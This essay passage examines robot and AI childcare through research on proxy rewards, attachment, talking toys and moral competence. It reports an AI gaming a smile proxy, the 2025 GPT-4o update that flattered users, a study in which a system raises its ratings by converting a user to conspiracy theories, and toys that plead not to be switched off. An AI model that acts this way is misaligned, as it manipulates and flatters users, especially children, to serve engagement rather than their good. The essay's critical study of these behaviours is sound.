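A proxy for a child's good, such as how often she smiles, can work well until a machine starts looking for ways to increase it. Suppose a robot can only build a den with Nell or read to her. Building the den produces 6 smiles and does her 5 points of good, while reading produces 4 of each. The robot picks the den because it produces more smiles, and the den is also better for her. Then an update lets the robot play cartoons and open the biscuit tin, which together produce 9 smiles and do her 2 points of harm. The robot now makes the worst choice available, although its method hasn't changed and smiles still accompany what is good for her in most of her activities. The more things a robot can do,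 the more likely it is that one of them will raise the proxy without helping the child.

Scoring the robot by minutes of play also rewards it for competing with everyone else for the child's time. If Nell's brother comes in and they run off to the garden together, the robot loses points. Its maker might not mind this incentive, because a machine that children soon tire of will not sell. Sharkey and Sharkey noted that a robot carer would have to hold a child's attention for longer than television does, since children watching television eventually get fidgety and need an adult.

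OpenAI has already made a mistake of this kind with a product for the general public. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It called this an early assessment, and the ratings are probably only part of the explanation.

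Before OpenAI released the new version, most of its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had to weigh the experts' unease against the users' approval, and it went with the users. A robot company could make the same mistake if it tested its product by asking children whether they liked it.

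In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the bedtime model, this means raising *g*. That should reduce the flattery that people later regret, but someone who has come to rely on flattery may be satisfied with it for years. Adults complained about the update, but Nell is unlikely to complain that her robot agrees with her too often.

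### Changing what a child wants

Sharkey and Sharkey saved customer reviews of the Hello Kitty robot, including one from a parent who was delighted with it. She wrote that her son Max hardly talked to her any more and had stopped asking to go to the park or the zoo. If the review is genuine, Max was getting a larger share of what he wanted than before because he wanted fewer things.

A robot can satisfy more of a child's preferences either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want something easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that common training methods can reward the second approach. The standard mathematical model of machine decision-making uses a single fixed function to score each outcome. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, which the machine's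 actions can change, so the same person may score the same event differently on Monday and on Friday.

Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the idea, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. His ratings add up to zero after the second theory and are positive after the third. If the system maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step, over three or more steps, it will convert him, even though he at first wanted never to see such theories. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average score is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

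Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait, for example, wins a click but loses the user's trust later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight rules for whose preferences a machine should satisfy. For Nell, the rules would work roughly as follows.

| Rule | What the robot tries to satisfy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
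| Real-time reward | What Nell wants at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | What she wants at the end, applied to everything before | It pays even more to win her over by then |
| Initial reward | What she wants at the start, for ever | The robot holds her to a four-year-old's tastes |
| Natural shifts | What she would have wanted at each stage without the robot | The robot can't help her to want anything better |
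| Constrained real-time reward | What she wants at each moment, provided her wants develop as they would have anyway | There may be little the robot can do |
| Myopic reward | What she wants right now, ignoring all later effects | Some bad influences work at once |
| Privileged reward | The preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick them |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Only what all her possible preferences rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be all that qualifies |

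None of the eight approaches works in every case, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that no simple solution exists. They are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without any such theory.

Several of these rules depend on how a person's wants would have developed without the machine. That makes some sense for Bob, who was an adult with settled opinions. Nell's wants will develop under somebody's influence whatever the robot does, and if it does nothing, her parents, her brother and the television will have more influence. Changing her wants is also part of a carer's job, which includes getting her to like vegetables and to care whether her brother has had a turn.

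So a rule against influencing Nell would be a mistake, but it is hard to write one that separates good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe an influence that looks welcome. Few people would object if Bob's system had led him to prefer vegetables. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) stresses that once preferences can change, "alignment", or making a machine do what people want, has no definite meaning until someone says which preferences should count.

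Millum's discussion of parents suggests that the mathematics leaves out how the robot changes what a child wants. He says it would generally be wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent to stop him wanting whisky, but that there is nothing wrong with showing him the evidence that heavy drinking causes cancer. Both could have the same effect on what he wants, so only the method makes the hypnosis wrong. Parents may shape a child's values too, and Millum thinks they would fail her if they refused to, but they wrong her if they leave her unable to think for herself. By this standard, the robot may not keep Nell at home by making a sad noise whenever she picks up her coat, but it may get her to love the park by taking her there, since she can see what it is doing and will go on loving the park without the robot.

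Watching what Nell chooses can't settle which of her wants should count. When an adult picks the late film over a good night's sleep, others usually presume that she can weigh the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, young children can't yet form stable beliefs, appreciate what their options will lead to, or hold on to consistent desires and act on them. Tamar Schapiro goes further and argues that a child isn't yet making real choices, because she has no settled will to order her impulses. That seems too strong for a child of ten. But a robot that inferred Nell's values from her behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, would conclude that she didn't care about the next morning.

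A child's choices are much better evidence of how she feels. If she hides behind the sofa whenever a particular babysitter arrives, her parents should find out why.

### Waiting for the second marshmallow

An engineer who knew this might make the opposite mistake and build a robot that sacrifices Nell's present for a future nobody can predict. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robot that takes a child's doughnuts away so that she won't become obese.

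People who want children to put the future first often cite the marshmallow test. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues offered children at Stanford University's nursery school a treat, such as a marshmallow, and promised a bigger one, often two marshmallows, to any child who waited alone until the researcher came back. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer later did better on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The correlation was 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for the mathematical part, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But these figures came from only 35 children, who had waited with the treats in view and no advice on how to resist them.

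Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the analysis in 2018 with a much larger and more varied group, focusing on about 550 children whose mothers had no college degree. Each extra minute a child waited at four was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at fifteen. This link was about half as strong as in the original study, and it shrank by a further two-thirds when the researchers controlled for the children's families, homes and early abilities. Most of what remained depended on whether a child could wait for 20 seconds. Waiting barely predicted the children's behaviour at fifteen.

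Watts and other colleagues followed 702 children from the same project to age 26 and reported in 2024 that the test did not reliably predict how they were doing as adults. Children who had waited longer tended to have slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index, but almost all the links disappeared after similar adjustments.

Sabine Doebel and colleagues replied that some of the 2018 study's adjustments went too far. If a child's early abilities are part of what helps her to wait, adjusting for them also removes some of the effect of self-control. This criticism is fair, so waiting may matter more than the adjusted figures suggest. But none of these studies trained children to wait and then checked whether their lives went better, so they give little support to a robot that would make Nell miserable now to improve her character.

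A child's reason for not waiting also matters. In 2013, Celeste Kidd and colleagues gave the marshmallow test to 28 children who had just met either a reliable or an unreliable adult. The adult had promised them better art supplies, then either brought them or came back with an apology, and later did the same with stickers. Children with the reliable adult waited about twelve minutes on average, and the others about three. Eating the marshmallow is sensible if you doubt that a second one is coming. If Nell's robot says that she can watch the cartoon tomorrow, keeping that promise will teach her more about waiting than refusing the cartoon tonight.

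The bedtime model assumed that holding firm would certainly make the next 30 days better, but it can include this uncertainty. If the chance of improvement is only 50 per cent, holding firm scores about 8.3 at a *g* of 0.9, and giving in again scores higher. The chance must be about 70 per cent for holding firm to score higher. Insisting on a regular bedtime is probably worthwhile for most four-year-olds, but replacing the submarine with an hour of extra arithmetic is not.

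### Who may decide

Somebody has to choose the discount factor, the penalty for dependence and how the robot may influence Nell. If a company sets these at the factory, it makes decisions about her upbringing that most parents don't know they have delegated.

Overriding someone's wishes for her own good is paternalism, and adults generally resent it. Robert Noggle observes in *Special Agents* that the ordinary relationship between parent and child would be paternalistic oppression if the child were an adult, so parents' authority needs a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons for denying children choices that would limit them later: they can't yet make considered choices, childhood has largely irreversible effects on the rest of life, and being able to choose makes a life better. These are good reasons for somebody to overrule Nell at bedtime, but they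 don't show that it should be her parents, though most people assume that parents know their own child best and will have to live with the results.

Article 3 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child requires courts, welfare institutions, public authorities and legislatures to make a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. Nearly every country has ratified the convention, though the United States has not. The drafters debated the stronger word "paramount", which would have let a child's interests override everything else, but chose the weaker wording. *Changing perspective* (Zoll and Spielhagen, 2010), a comment on the Sharkeys' article, proposed that the discussion of robot nannies focus on the child's best interests rather than on avoiding harm.

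An engineer should not take "best" literally. It might be best for Nell if her mother spent every waking minute on her, but nobody can demand that, and her brother matters as much as she does. Child welfare policy usually requires parents to provide good enough care and lets them decide what to do beyond that. In one of Millum's examples, a mother takes a better job in another city, although her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She seems entitled to weigh her own interests against his, but a robot built to maximise his interests would have to oppose the move.

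Parents and the state can also disagree about a child's future without hearing from the child. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats the case as a test of Feinberg's right to an open future. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had told the court what she wanted. He argued that the children's own futures were at stake and that they might have wished to become pianists or astronauts.

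Article 12 of the Convention gives any child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters that affect her, and requires others to give them "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child". Nell has no veto at four, but her opinion should count for more at nine and a great deal at fifteen, so a robot that enforced the same bedtime throughout would be wrong even if it had been right at the start. Her parents can also make the rule about cartoons and still want the robot to ask why she would like another one, because she may say that there is something in the wardrobe, and then somebody should go and look.

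## What is known about children who spend time with robots?

No study has tested long-term care of children by an autonomous robot, so nobody can tell Nell's parents how she would turn out after several years in a robot's care. Researchers have watched children play with robots, mostly for short periods with an adult nearby, and psychologists have studied children neglected by human carers. People who argue about robot nannies disagree mainly over how far this evidence applies to a robot that looks after a child every day.

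### Five months with QRIO

From March to July 2005, about a dozen toddlers at a university nursery in San Diego had regular visits from QRIO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, describe 45 sessions with it, averaging 50 minutes each. The children, mostly between 18 months and two years old, could leave for another room or the playground whenever they liked.

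QRIO could dance, sit down and wave, but at first it responded so slowly that children had gone by the time it waved at them. From the eleventh session it giggled as soon as anyone touched its head, which often got the children playing with it. Students who later watched recordings turned a dial to rate how good the interaction looked. Their ratings rose during the first 27 sessions, then fell sharply during the next 15, when the researchers made QRIO predictable and on some days had it dance to the same song 20 times in a row. The ratings recovered in the last three sessions, when QRIO had its full range of behaviour again.

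The researchers also put a teddy bear and a lifeless toy robot in the room. The children were often rough with the toy robot but never with QRIO. By the end they hugged QRIO more than the toy robot, and they never hugged the teddy. When QRIO lay down at the end of a session because its battery was low, they often put a blanket over it and said "night-night". They came to touch it mainly on the hands and arms, as they did when they touched each other on purpose.

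Tanaka and colleagues conclude that the toddlers bonded with QRIO and came to treat it more as a peer than as a toy. That fairly describes the hugs and blankets, but a child's bond with a parent involves more. The researchers did not test whether a frightened toddler would go to QRIO for comfort, or whether its visits affected the children's development. They also had no similar class without a robot for comparison. Some of the gentleness came from the teachers, who taught the children to be careful with QRIO so that they wouldn't learn to push each other over. A human operator sent the robot a hint about every two minutes, such as which way to walk, although the researchers thought it could nearly have managed alone. Tanaka was affiliated with Sony, which built QRIO.

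### A robot dog and a stuffed one

Children don't always treat a robot as their descriptions of it would suggest. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, published in full in 2006, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues gave 80 children individual sessions with Sony's robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. Half the children were about three or four and the rest about five or six. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, a quarter of the children described AIBO as alive and around two-thirds thought it had mental states, but they said much the same about the stuffed dog. They behaved differently towards the two, however. In the 2,360 actions the researchers classified, the children mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO 39 times. They were also warier of AIBO and tried more often to interact with it as if it might respond.

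The Sharkeys think this shows that the children treated AIBO more like a living creature. But a child may also hesitate to hit an unfamiliar machine that moves by itself, and throwing a stuffed dog across the room can be part of a game. One session isn't enough to tell respect from caution, or to show how the children would have treated AIBO after a month, when the novelty might have worn off. Tanaka and colleagues mention that people typically lost interest in the commercial robots of the time after less than ten hours.

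Older children can also be generous to robots. Sharkey and Sharkey describe research by Sherry Turkle and colleagues, who introduced 60 children aged five to thirteen to two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When one of the robots, Kismet, failed to speak, children explained that it was deaf, shy or asleep. They still thought of the robots as possible friends after the researchers had shown them the machinery. Such excuses do little harm during a laboratory visit, but a child who spends every afternoon with a robot might make them when it fails to notice that she is upset, and her parents might never hear about the failure.

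### Copying a robot's mistakes

Children may also believe a robot, or at least go along with it, when it is plainly wrong. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In Asch's experiment, a participant hears several other people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth, then answers the same question. The task is easy, but the other people work for the experimenter, and in most rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Vollmer's team replaced them with three small humanoid robots and tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth. Twenty-one children did the test alone and 22 did it with the robots, which were wrong in 12 of the 18 rounds.

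In those 12 rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who were alone, and 74 per cent of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. A child who picked at random between the two wrong lines would have matched the robots half the time, so the robots did have some influence. These children still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so they gave the robots' wrong answer less than one time in five. Adults who took the same test were swayed by people but not by robots.

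The experiment had no group of children who answered after other children, so we can't tell whether robots influence a child more or less than her classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. This possibility would matter less in a home, because a child whose parents have put a robot in charge has the same reason to defer to it. She would also have time to learn how often the robot was wrong, which might make her trust it less, though nobody has tested this.

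### What a baby needs from a carer

Sharkey and Sharkey think it would be unethical to leave children in a robot's care for a long time as an experiment, so they argue instead from research on attachment, a baby's deep emotional bond with her main carer. Their conclusion is about children up to the age of five whom a robot looks after all or nearly all the time.

Sharkey and Sharkey start from the finding that a baby becomes securely attached when her carer notices her signals and responds to them promptly and appropriately. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth and her colleagues observed that mothers of insecurely attached babies were worse at reading these signals, and would play with a baby who was tired or feed one who wanted company. The Sharkeys accept that a robot could respond promptly, but they doubt that it could respond appropriately. QRIO giggled when a toddler patted its head, and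 it would have giggled even if she had been crying. A good carer works out why a child is crying, because a child who has lost a toy needs a very different response from one who has been abused. The Sharkeys conclude that a child cared for almost entirely by robots would at best become insecurely attached, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

Babies also look to their carers to find out what is safe. In a well-known experiment, a baby crawls towards what looks like a sheer drop, covered with clear plastic so that she can't fall. If her mother smiles, she usually carries on, and if her mother looks frightened, she backs away. A robot could easily produce both expressions, but to produce the right one it would have to predict what the baby was about to do and assess whether that was sensible for her.

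The Sharkeys wrote this in 2010, and machines have since become much better at interpreting situations. At least for children old enough to talk, the weakest part of their argument is therefore the claim that robots could not respond appropriately. That claim still looks sound for an eight-month-old, because she can't explain what is wrong and no one has shown that a robot can reliably work it out.

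A robot might still be better than almost no care. In Romania, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 136 young children in orphanages to foster families and the rest to remain where they were. At four and a half, the children assigned to remain had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for the fostered children and 109 for children who had grown up with their own families. These results show how badly neglect can harm a child, but not how much of the harm a robot would prevent, because children in the orphanages lacked so many things at once.

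Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s come closer to the question. He raised baby monkeys with artificial mothers made of wire, some of which he covered in soft cloth. The babies clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one fed them, and with it nearby they explored a strange room more bravely. But they grew up rocking and clutching themselves and could not behave normally with other monkeys. In later research, monkeys whose cloth mother swung from the ceiling developed more normally, and monkeys that grew up with dogs did better still.

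The Sharkeys infer that a robot might be better than nothing in a place like the Romanian orphanages, but only as a last resort, and they worry that this reasoning would become an excuse for not hiring staff. The swinging mother gives slightly more reason for hope than they suggest. If movement alone helped, a robot that moved and answered might help more, though it might still be much less help than a dog.

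### More like television?

Joanna Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, agrees with much of this but thinks the situation the Sharkeys describe will hardly ever happen. No company wants to be liable for damage to children, so she expects manufacturers to sell robots as toys or monitors and to print warnings on the box about adult supervision. She thinks parents will discover that a robot keeps a child busy, and that most will use it much as they use television, with somebody responsible close enough to deal with an emergency. Bryson fears that if critics exaggerate the danger, parents will ignore the important parts of the warning.

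Her prediction about marketing was partly right. Most companies sell talking machines for children as toys or companions, but Faraday Future talks openly about a future babysitter, and toy makers advertise relief for exhausted parents.

Bryson also warns that because robots respond much more reliably than people do, some children may come to prefer them and bond less well with their parents and friends. Children can enjoy always getting an answer and still tire of hearing the same one. The toddlers in San Diego got bored when QRIO repeated itself, but they loved its giggle, which came every time. Bryson allows that a reliable companion might also comfort children and make them more confident. She suggests studying people who already prefer computer opponents to human ones in online games, though she notes that even if these people were more withdrawn, this would not prove that the machines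 were bad for them.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) explain in their reply, *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, that they chose the extreme case deliberately. Engineers sometimes load a system until it breaks, then work backwards to find where the trouble began, and the Sharkeys wanted psychologists to do the same with robot care. They report that nearly all the researchers who commented on their article thought exclusive care by robots was a bad idea. They also accept Bryson's point that companies will probably avoid advertising robots as nannies, but they don't find it reassuring. Another commentator, Blay Whitby, had described parents who start by leaving a child with a robot for a few minutes and gradually leave her for longer under pressure from long working hours.

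The Sharkeys and Bryson disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. The Sharkeys had already written that occasional use might be no worse than a few hours of television, and Bryson does not defend leaving a baby with a robot all day. They differ over how far ordinary parents will move from occasional use towards all-day care. Bryson's own comparison with television is not very reassuring on this point, since she remarks that parents largely ignore medical advice about it.

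Zoll and Spielhagen, who also commented on the article, thought even short periods with a robot could be worse than television because a robot that interacts with a child encourages her to form a relationship with it. The Sharkeys report that they also argued that doing no harm isn't enough, and that someone should show a robot benefits children before families use it. That seems reasonable for a robot that replaces time with a person, but perhaps not for one that replaces a cartoon.

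### Touch, smell and shared feeling

Evers and Farisco, in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children’s Brain Development*, list what a baby's brain needs from the people around her, including touch, smell, eye contact, facial expressions she can imitate, and emotional responses that teach her which feelings suit which events. A robot can already sing a lullaby, and an artificial smile may be good enough for some purposes. But today's robots have no warm skin, heartbeat or human smell, so Evers and Farisco think they are poorly suited to the needs that depend on a body, though future robots may be different.

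The timing matters because connections between brain cells tend to disappear if the brain doesn't use them. Evers and Farisco cite experiments in which researchers closed one eye of a newborn animal for several weeks and permanently damaged its sight. These experiments show that the brain needs some experiences early, but they don't show that a carer's smell or gaze is among them. Babies may be fairly adaptable. Atsushi Senju and colleagues found that the sighted babies of blind parents paid less attention to where adults were looking but otherwise had typical social skills. However, these babies had parents who held them and talked to them. A robot might lack several items on the list at once, and no one knows how well a baby would make up for that.

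Evers and Farisco also discuss what they call mutuality. A father who smiles back at his baby is usually pleased to see her, but a robot can copy the smile without being pleased. They leave open whether a perfect imitation would be enough for the child, and point out that tired human carers often pretend to be cheerful too.

Evers and Farisco warn against comparing robots with idealized parents, because some parents are violent. They think a neutral robot would arguably be better than an adult who hurts a child. That is hard to dispute, but such a child needs a safer person to live with, and a robot in the house could make it easier for everyone to put off finding one. Evers and Farisco also think children learn to cope with feelings, including unpleasant ones, by being around people who have them. A child used mostly to robots might find an angry grandmother frightening enough to withdraw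 from her.

The effects of a childcare robot depend largely on what it replaces. In Sweden, where 86 per cent of children aged one to five were in nursery in 2022, Evers and Farisco think that an evening with a robot could take away too much of a child's remaining time with her family. In Italy, where nursery places are scarcer, a robot could give mothers time to work or study. They also raise the possibility that a government could close good nurseries because robots were cheaper.

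The surgeon Dana Suskind shares their concern about early childhood. WXXI News' *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), a report from NPR's Planet Money, describes how she gave deaf children cochlear implants and noticed that some then learned to talk easily while others struggled. She came to think that conversation with their carers explained much of the difference. Suskind also relies on the psychologist Patricia Kuhl's "social gate" hypothesis, which holds that social interaction prepares a young child's brain to learn. In Kuhl's best-known experiment, American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when the speaker was in the room, but not when they were played recordings of the same speaker.

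Suskind thinks AI might open this gate, though television could not. A talking toy could then teach a small child a great deal, but a company would decide what it taught and might care most about keeping the child's attention. Suskind wants parents to keep AI away from children in their first years. According to WXXI News, she tells the story of a French physician who tested one of the first infant formulas, from the nineteenth century, on four newborns. All four died within days. The story is a good reason to test a substitute before selling it, but it doesn't show that every substitute for human care must fail, since chemists eventually made formula that babies thrive on.

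### Lessons, therapy and practice at being good

There is some evidence that young children can learn from a robot. *Sociable robot improves toddler vocabulary skills* (Movellan, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2009) reports that a cheap robot improved the vocabulary of children aged 18 to 24 months when it was put in a childcare centre for two weeks to teach them words. Unlike QRIO, this robot worked without an operator. It is the closest to an autonomous carer in any of these studies, although its only task was to teach words.

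*Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* (Constantinescu et al., 2022) reviews other benefits. Robots seem to teach children better than programs on a computer screen do, probably because robots have bodies. They have also kept children company in hospital. The most promising results come from therapy for autistic children, some of whom respond more to a robot than to a person. Researchers don't know why, but one suggestion is that a robot's predictable answers are less overwhelming. Bryson worries about the effect of this predictability on children who find people easy enough to be with.

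In most of these studies, many of the children were meeting a complex robot for the first time, so excitement could explain part of their enthusiasm. Constantinescu and colleagues also point out that researchers have followed hardly any children over years, partly because manufacturers don't build these robots to hold a child's interest for more than a few weeks or months.

Constantinescu and colleagues' own argument is about friendship. Aristotle distinguished friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who love each other for their good character. Constantinescu and colleagues agree with most philosophers that a robot can't be a friend of the third kind. But they think small children can't fully be such friends either, because they are still acquiring the virtues it requires. For a child, friendship is partly a game in which she tries out being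 loyal or generous. She can play it with an imaginary friend or a doll, and they think she can play it with a robot too. A child who saves a place for her robot at a tea party is practising thoughtfulness.

Robert Sparrow objects that although kicking a robot dog shows a cruel character, being kind to it doesn't show a good one, because a wise person would know that the kindness benefits nobody. He may be right about adults, but nobody expects a four-year-old to have practical wisdom. People praise children for being gentle with dolls because they hope the habit will spread.

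The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a more serious worry. She argues that people learn moral skills through practice that includes good examples and the chance to fail and try again. Nell learns something when a brother who doesn't get his turn complains or walks off, but her robot will probably keep playing without complaint. Constantinescu and colleagues accept that their argument depends on good design, and they would not let a robot return a child's affection as if it were a true friend.

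A talking robot also leaves a child less to imagine than a doll does, because it supplies the answers. When a child asks her toy bear what it thinks, she has to make up the answer and imagine what somebody else might feel, and she always knows at some level that she is pretending.

### Talking toys in 2025 and 2026

Researchers at the University of Cambridge watched young children play with Gabbo, a talking plush toy from the company Curio. Their study appeared in March 2026 and was the first to observe a group of children and parents with an AI toy already on sale, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews (2026). Gabbo handled turn-taking so badly that misunderstandings kept interrupting the children's games. It also suited one child at a time, whereas children of this age usually want to play with other people. One girl told Gabbo that she loved it, and a boy called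 it his friend.

Common Dreams' *More Tech, Less Play*, an article strongly opposed to such toys, describes an exchange from the same study. A three-year-old boy called Joshua kept asking Gabbo whether it was sad. It eventually replied that it felt great and asked what was on his mind. When he said that he was sad, it told him not to worry, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what they should talk about next. The exchange illustrates what the Sharkeys feared, a prompt reply that misses the point. Joshua may have been trying to talk about his own feelings from the start. However, one conversation can't show how often this happens, and busy adults also brush off sad children.

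The American consumer group PIRG has tested several toys by having adults talk to them. Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*, reports that Kumma, a $99 bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told the testers where to find potentially dangerous objects and had sexually explicit conversations with them. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy said in mid-November 2025 that it had withdrawn the bear, but put it back on sale before the end of the month, claiming to have tested it rigorously and improved its safety software.

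Tests like these show what a toy can say, but not what a child is likely to hear, since testers often press a toy much harder than a child would. A toy can also do harm when it works as intended. According to SoylentNews, PIRG found that the Miko 3 robot sometimes seemed upset when a tester tried to turn it off, and suggested doing something else instead. Curio's toy Grok responded similarly to a tester who said she wanted to leave, though the Cambridge researchers did not see this with Gabbo, another Curio toy. A four-year-old who has just learned that it is unkind to walk away from a friend would find such a plea hard to ignore, and her kindness would raise the company's usage figures.

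### When Moxie's maker closed

Children can also lose a robot when the company that makes it closes. The Californian company Embodied sold Moxie, a small robot with an animated face, for about $800 as a companion for children aged five to ten. In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing because an investor had pulled out. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so the robots would soon stop working. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them break the news, and some parents posted videos of their children crying. The company later offered software that let technically able owners run Moxie from a computer at home.

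Children also lose people they love when babysitters move away or grandparents die, and most recover with help from the adults who remain. But a babysitter who moves away can still visit or phone, and she doesn't leave all the families she has worked for at once. The videos show that some children were very upset at the time, but not whether the loss did lasting harm. The children with the most reason to be upset may have been those with the fewest other friends.

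Psychologists who study attachment look for distress at separation, among other things, so a robot's departure is a chance to learn what the robot meant to a child. QRIO's last session with the toddlers in San Diego was in July 2005. Tanaka and colleagues spent two years analysing the videos, but their paper doesn't report whether any of the children looked for QRIO afterwards.

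## What would a robot need before it could make ethical decisions about a child?

Unlike QRIO and Moxie, which kept children company, a robot in charge of a child would have to decide when to stop the child from doing something, and it might have to use force. Sharkey and Sharkey discuss a child about to run into heavy traffic, a child holding matches, and a child eating doughnuts that a robot predicts will make her obese. They find it hard to deny that a robot should stop the first child if it can, but they think that letting robots restrain children could be a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics".

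### Traffic, matches and doughnuts

Suppose all three things happen on one Saturday to Kit, who is five, while a robot is minding him.

| | Traffic | Matches | Doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot must perceive | Kit's speed, the kerb and the cars | What is in the box, and what nearby could burn | What he has eaten lately and how he is growing |
| How far ahead it must predict | Two seconds | A few minutes | Several years |
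| What it must weigh | A fright or a bruise against his life | A burn or a fire against his chance to learn about matches | A tiny effect on his health against pleasure, a friend's party and his later attitude to food |
| What it needs authority to do | Grab him without asking | Take something out of his hands | Set his family's rules about food |

If Kit is four metres from the kerb and runs at three metres a second, he will be in the road in about 1.3 seconds, so the robot has no time to ring his mother first. The decision is easy because the possible harms are so unequal. Suppose being hit by a car counts as 1,000 points of harm and being grabbed needlessly counts as 5. If *p* is the chance that he will otherwise be hit, the robot should grab him when 1,000*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.5 per cent.

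Kit runs to the kerb on most walks, though, and nearly always stops. A robot with such a low threshold might grab him every time, and yanking a small child by the arm can partly dislocate the elbow, an injury doctors often see. A good babysitter would have taken Kit's hand before they reached the road, so even in the simplest case, the most important decision comes a minute before the emergency.

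The robot needs to know more to decide what to do about the matches. Kit may be about to set fire to the curtains or using an empty matchbox as a bed for a toy mouse. The robot has time to ask him what he is doing, stand between him and the curtains, and call his mother. It should take the box from him only if he goes to strike a match.

Nobody can say what one doughnut will do to Kit's health, so the robot would have to judge a pattern of eating over years. Taking the doughnut away might also make things worse. In 1999 Jennifer Fisher and Leann Birch reported that when they restricted preschool children's access to a snack, the children became more interested in it and took more of it once they could. But even a robot that could predict these effects would have no reason to take the doughnut away. It could tell Kit's mother in the evening and let her decide.

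When the danger is less immediate, the robot needs more judgement but has more time to find a person who can supply it. This suggests that robots could deal with emergencies and leave everything else to adults. Conversation makes this division difficult, because a child who is in no physical danger may still need a good answer straight away. Kit might ask in the bath, for example, whether his grandfather died because Kit had been horrible to him.

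### Five elements of moral competence

In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, the psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz divide moral competence into five elements:

1. a system of norms;
2. a moral vocabulary;
3. moral cognition and affect, which means detecting and evaluating violations of norms, perhaps with some emotion;
4. moral decision making and action;
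5. moral communication, such as criticising, justifying and apologising.

Suppose Kit tears up a picture his friend Leah painted. A robot with a system of norms would know that this is usually wrong but is fine if they are making papier mâché. People recognise which norms apply from clues such as the place, the time of day, who is present and what they are doing together. The robot would also need words such as "on purpose" and "sorry". It would have to judge whether Kit meant to do it, decide whether to step in, and explain to him why Leah is crying.

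The judgement about intention can depend on a single detail. In an example from Malle and Scheutz, Sharon leaves a shop with a T-shirt she hasn't paid for, and about three-quarters of people judge that she did so intentionally. They should think differently on learning that she had tried it on and forgotten to take it off. A robot's tone could also upset people, even if its verdict was correct, if it coolly announced how much blame someone deserved for hitting a child in the face, because people expect moral criticism to come with some sign of concern.

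Malle and Scheutz separate competence from moral agency because they think the debate about agency mixes up the ability to decide, the mastery of norms, and whatever makes it appropriate for others to judge the agent. They also think criteria such as consciousness and free will raise more questions than they answer. Competence can also be partial. Young children notice many violations of norms but find it hard to apply the same norms to their own plans, so a child may tell on her brother for snatching a toy and then snatch it back.

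This separation is useful to parents, who can ask whether a robot notices that Leah is upset without first deciding whether it is conscious. However, the framework lists what ordinary people expect of each other and is not meant to define "true" moral competence. Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one of the other elements. That is a low standard for a robot in charge of a five-year-old, and a company could probably meet it with a good script.

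In 2017 Sharkey found no evidence that any artificial system had come close to having all five elements. Language models have since acquired the vocabulary and, in writing, much of the judgement and communication, but they have not been shown to notice trouble unprompted.

### What care requires

A child can need something even when nobody has broken a norm. If Leah goes home and Kit sits on the stairs looking at nothing, a robot that watches only for wrongdoing would find nothing to respond to.

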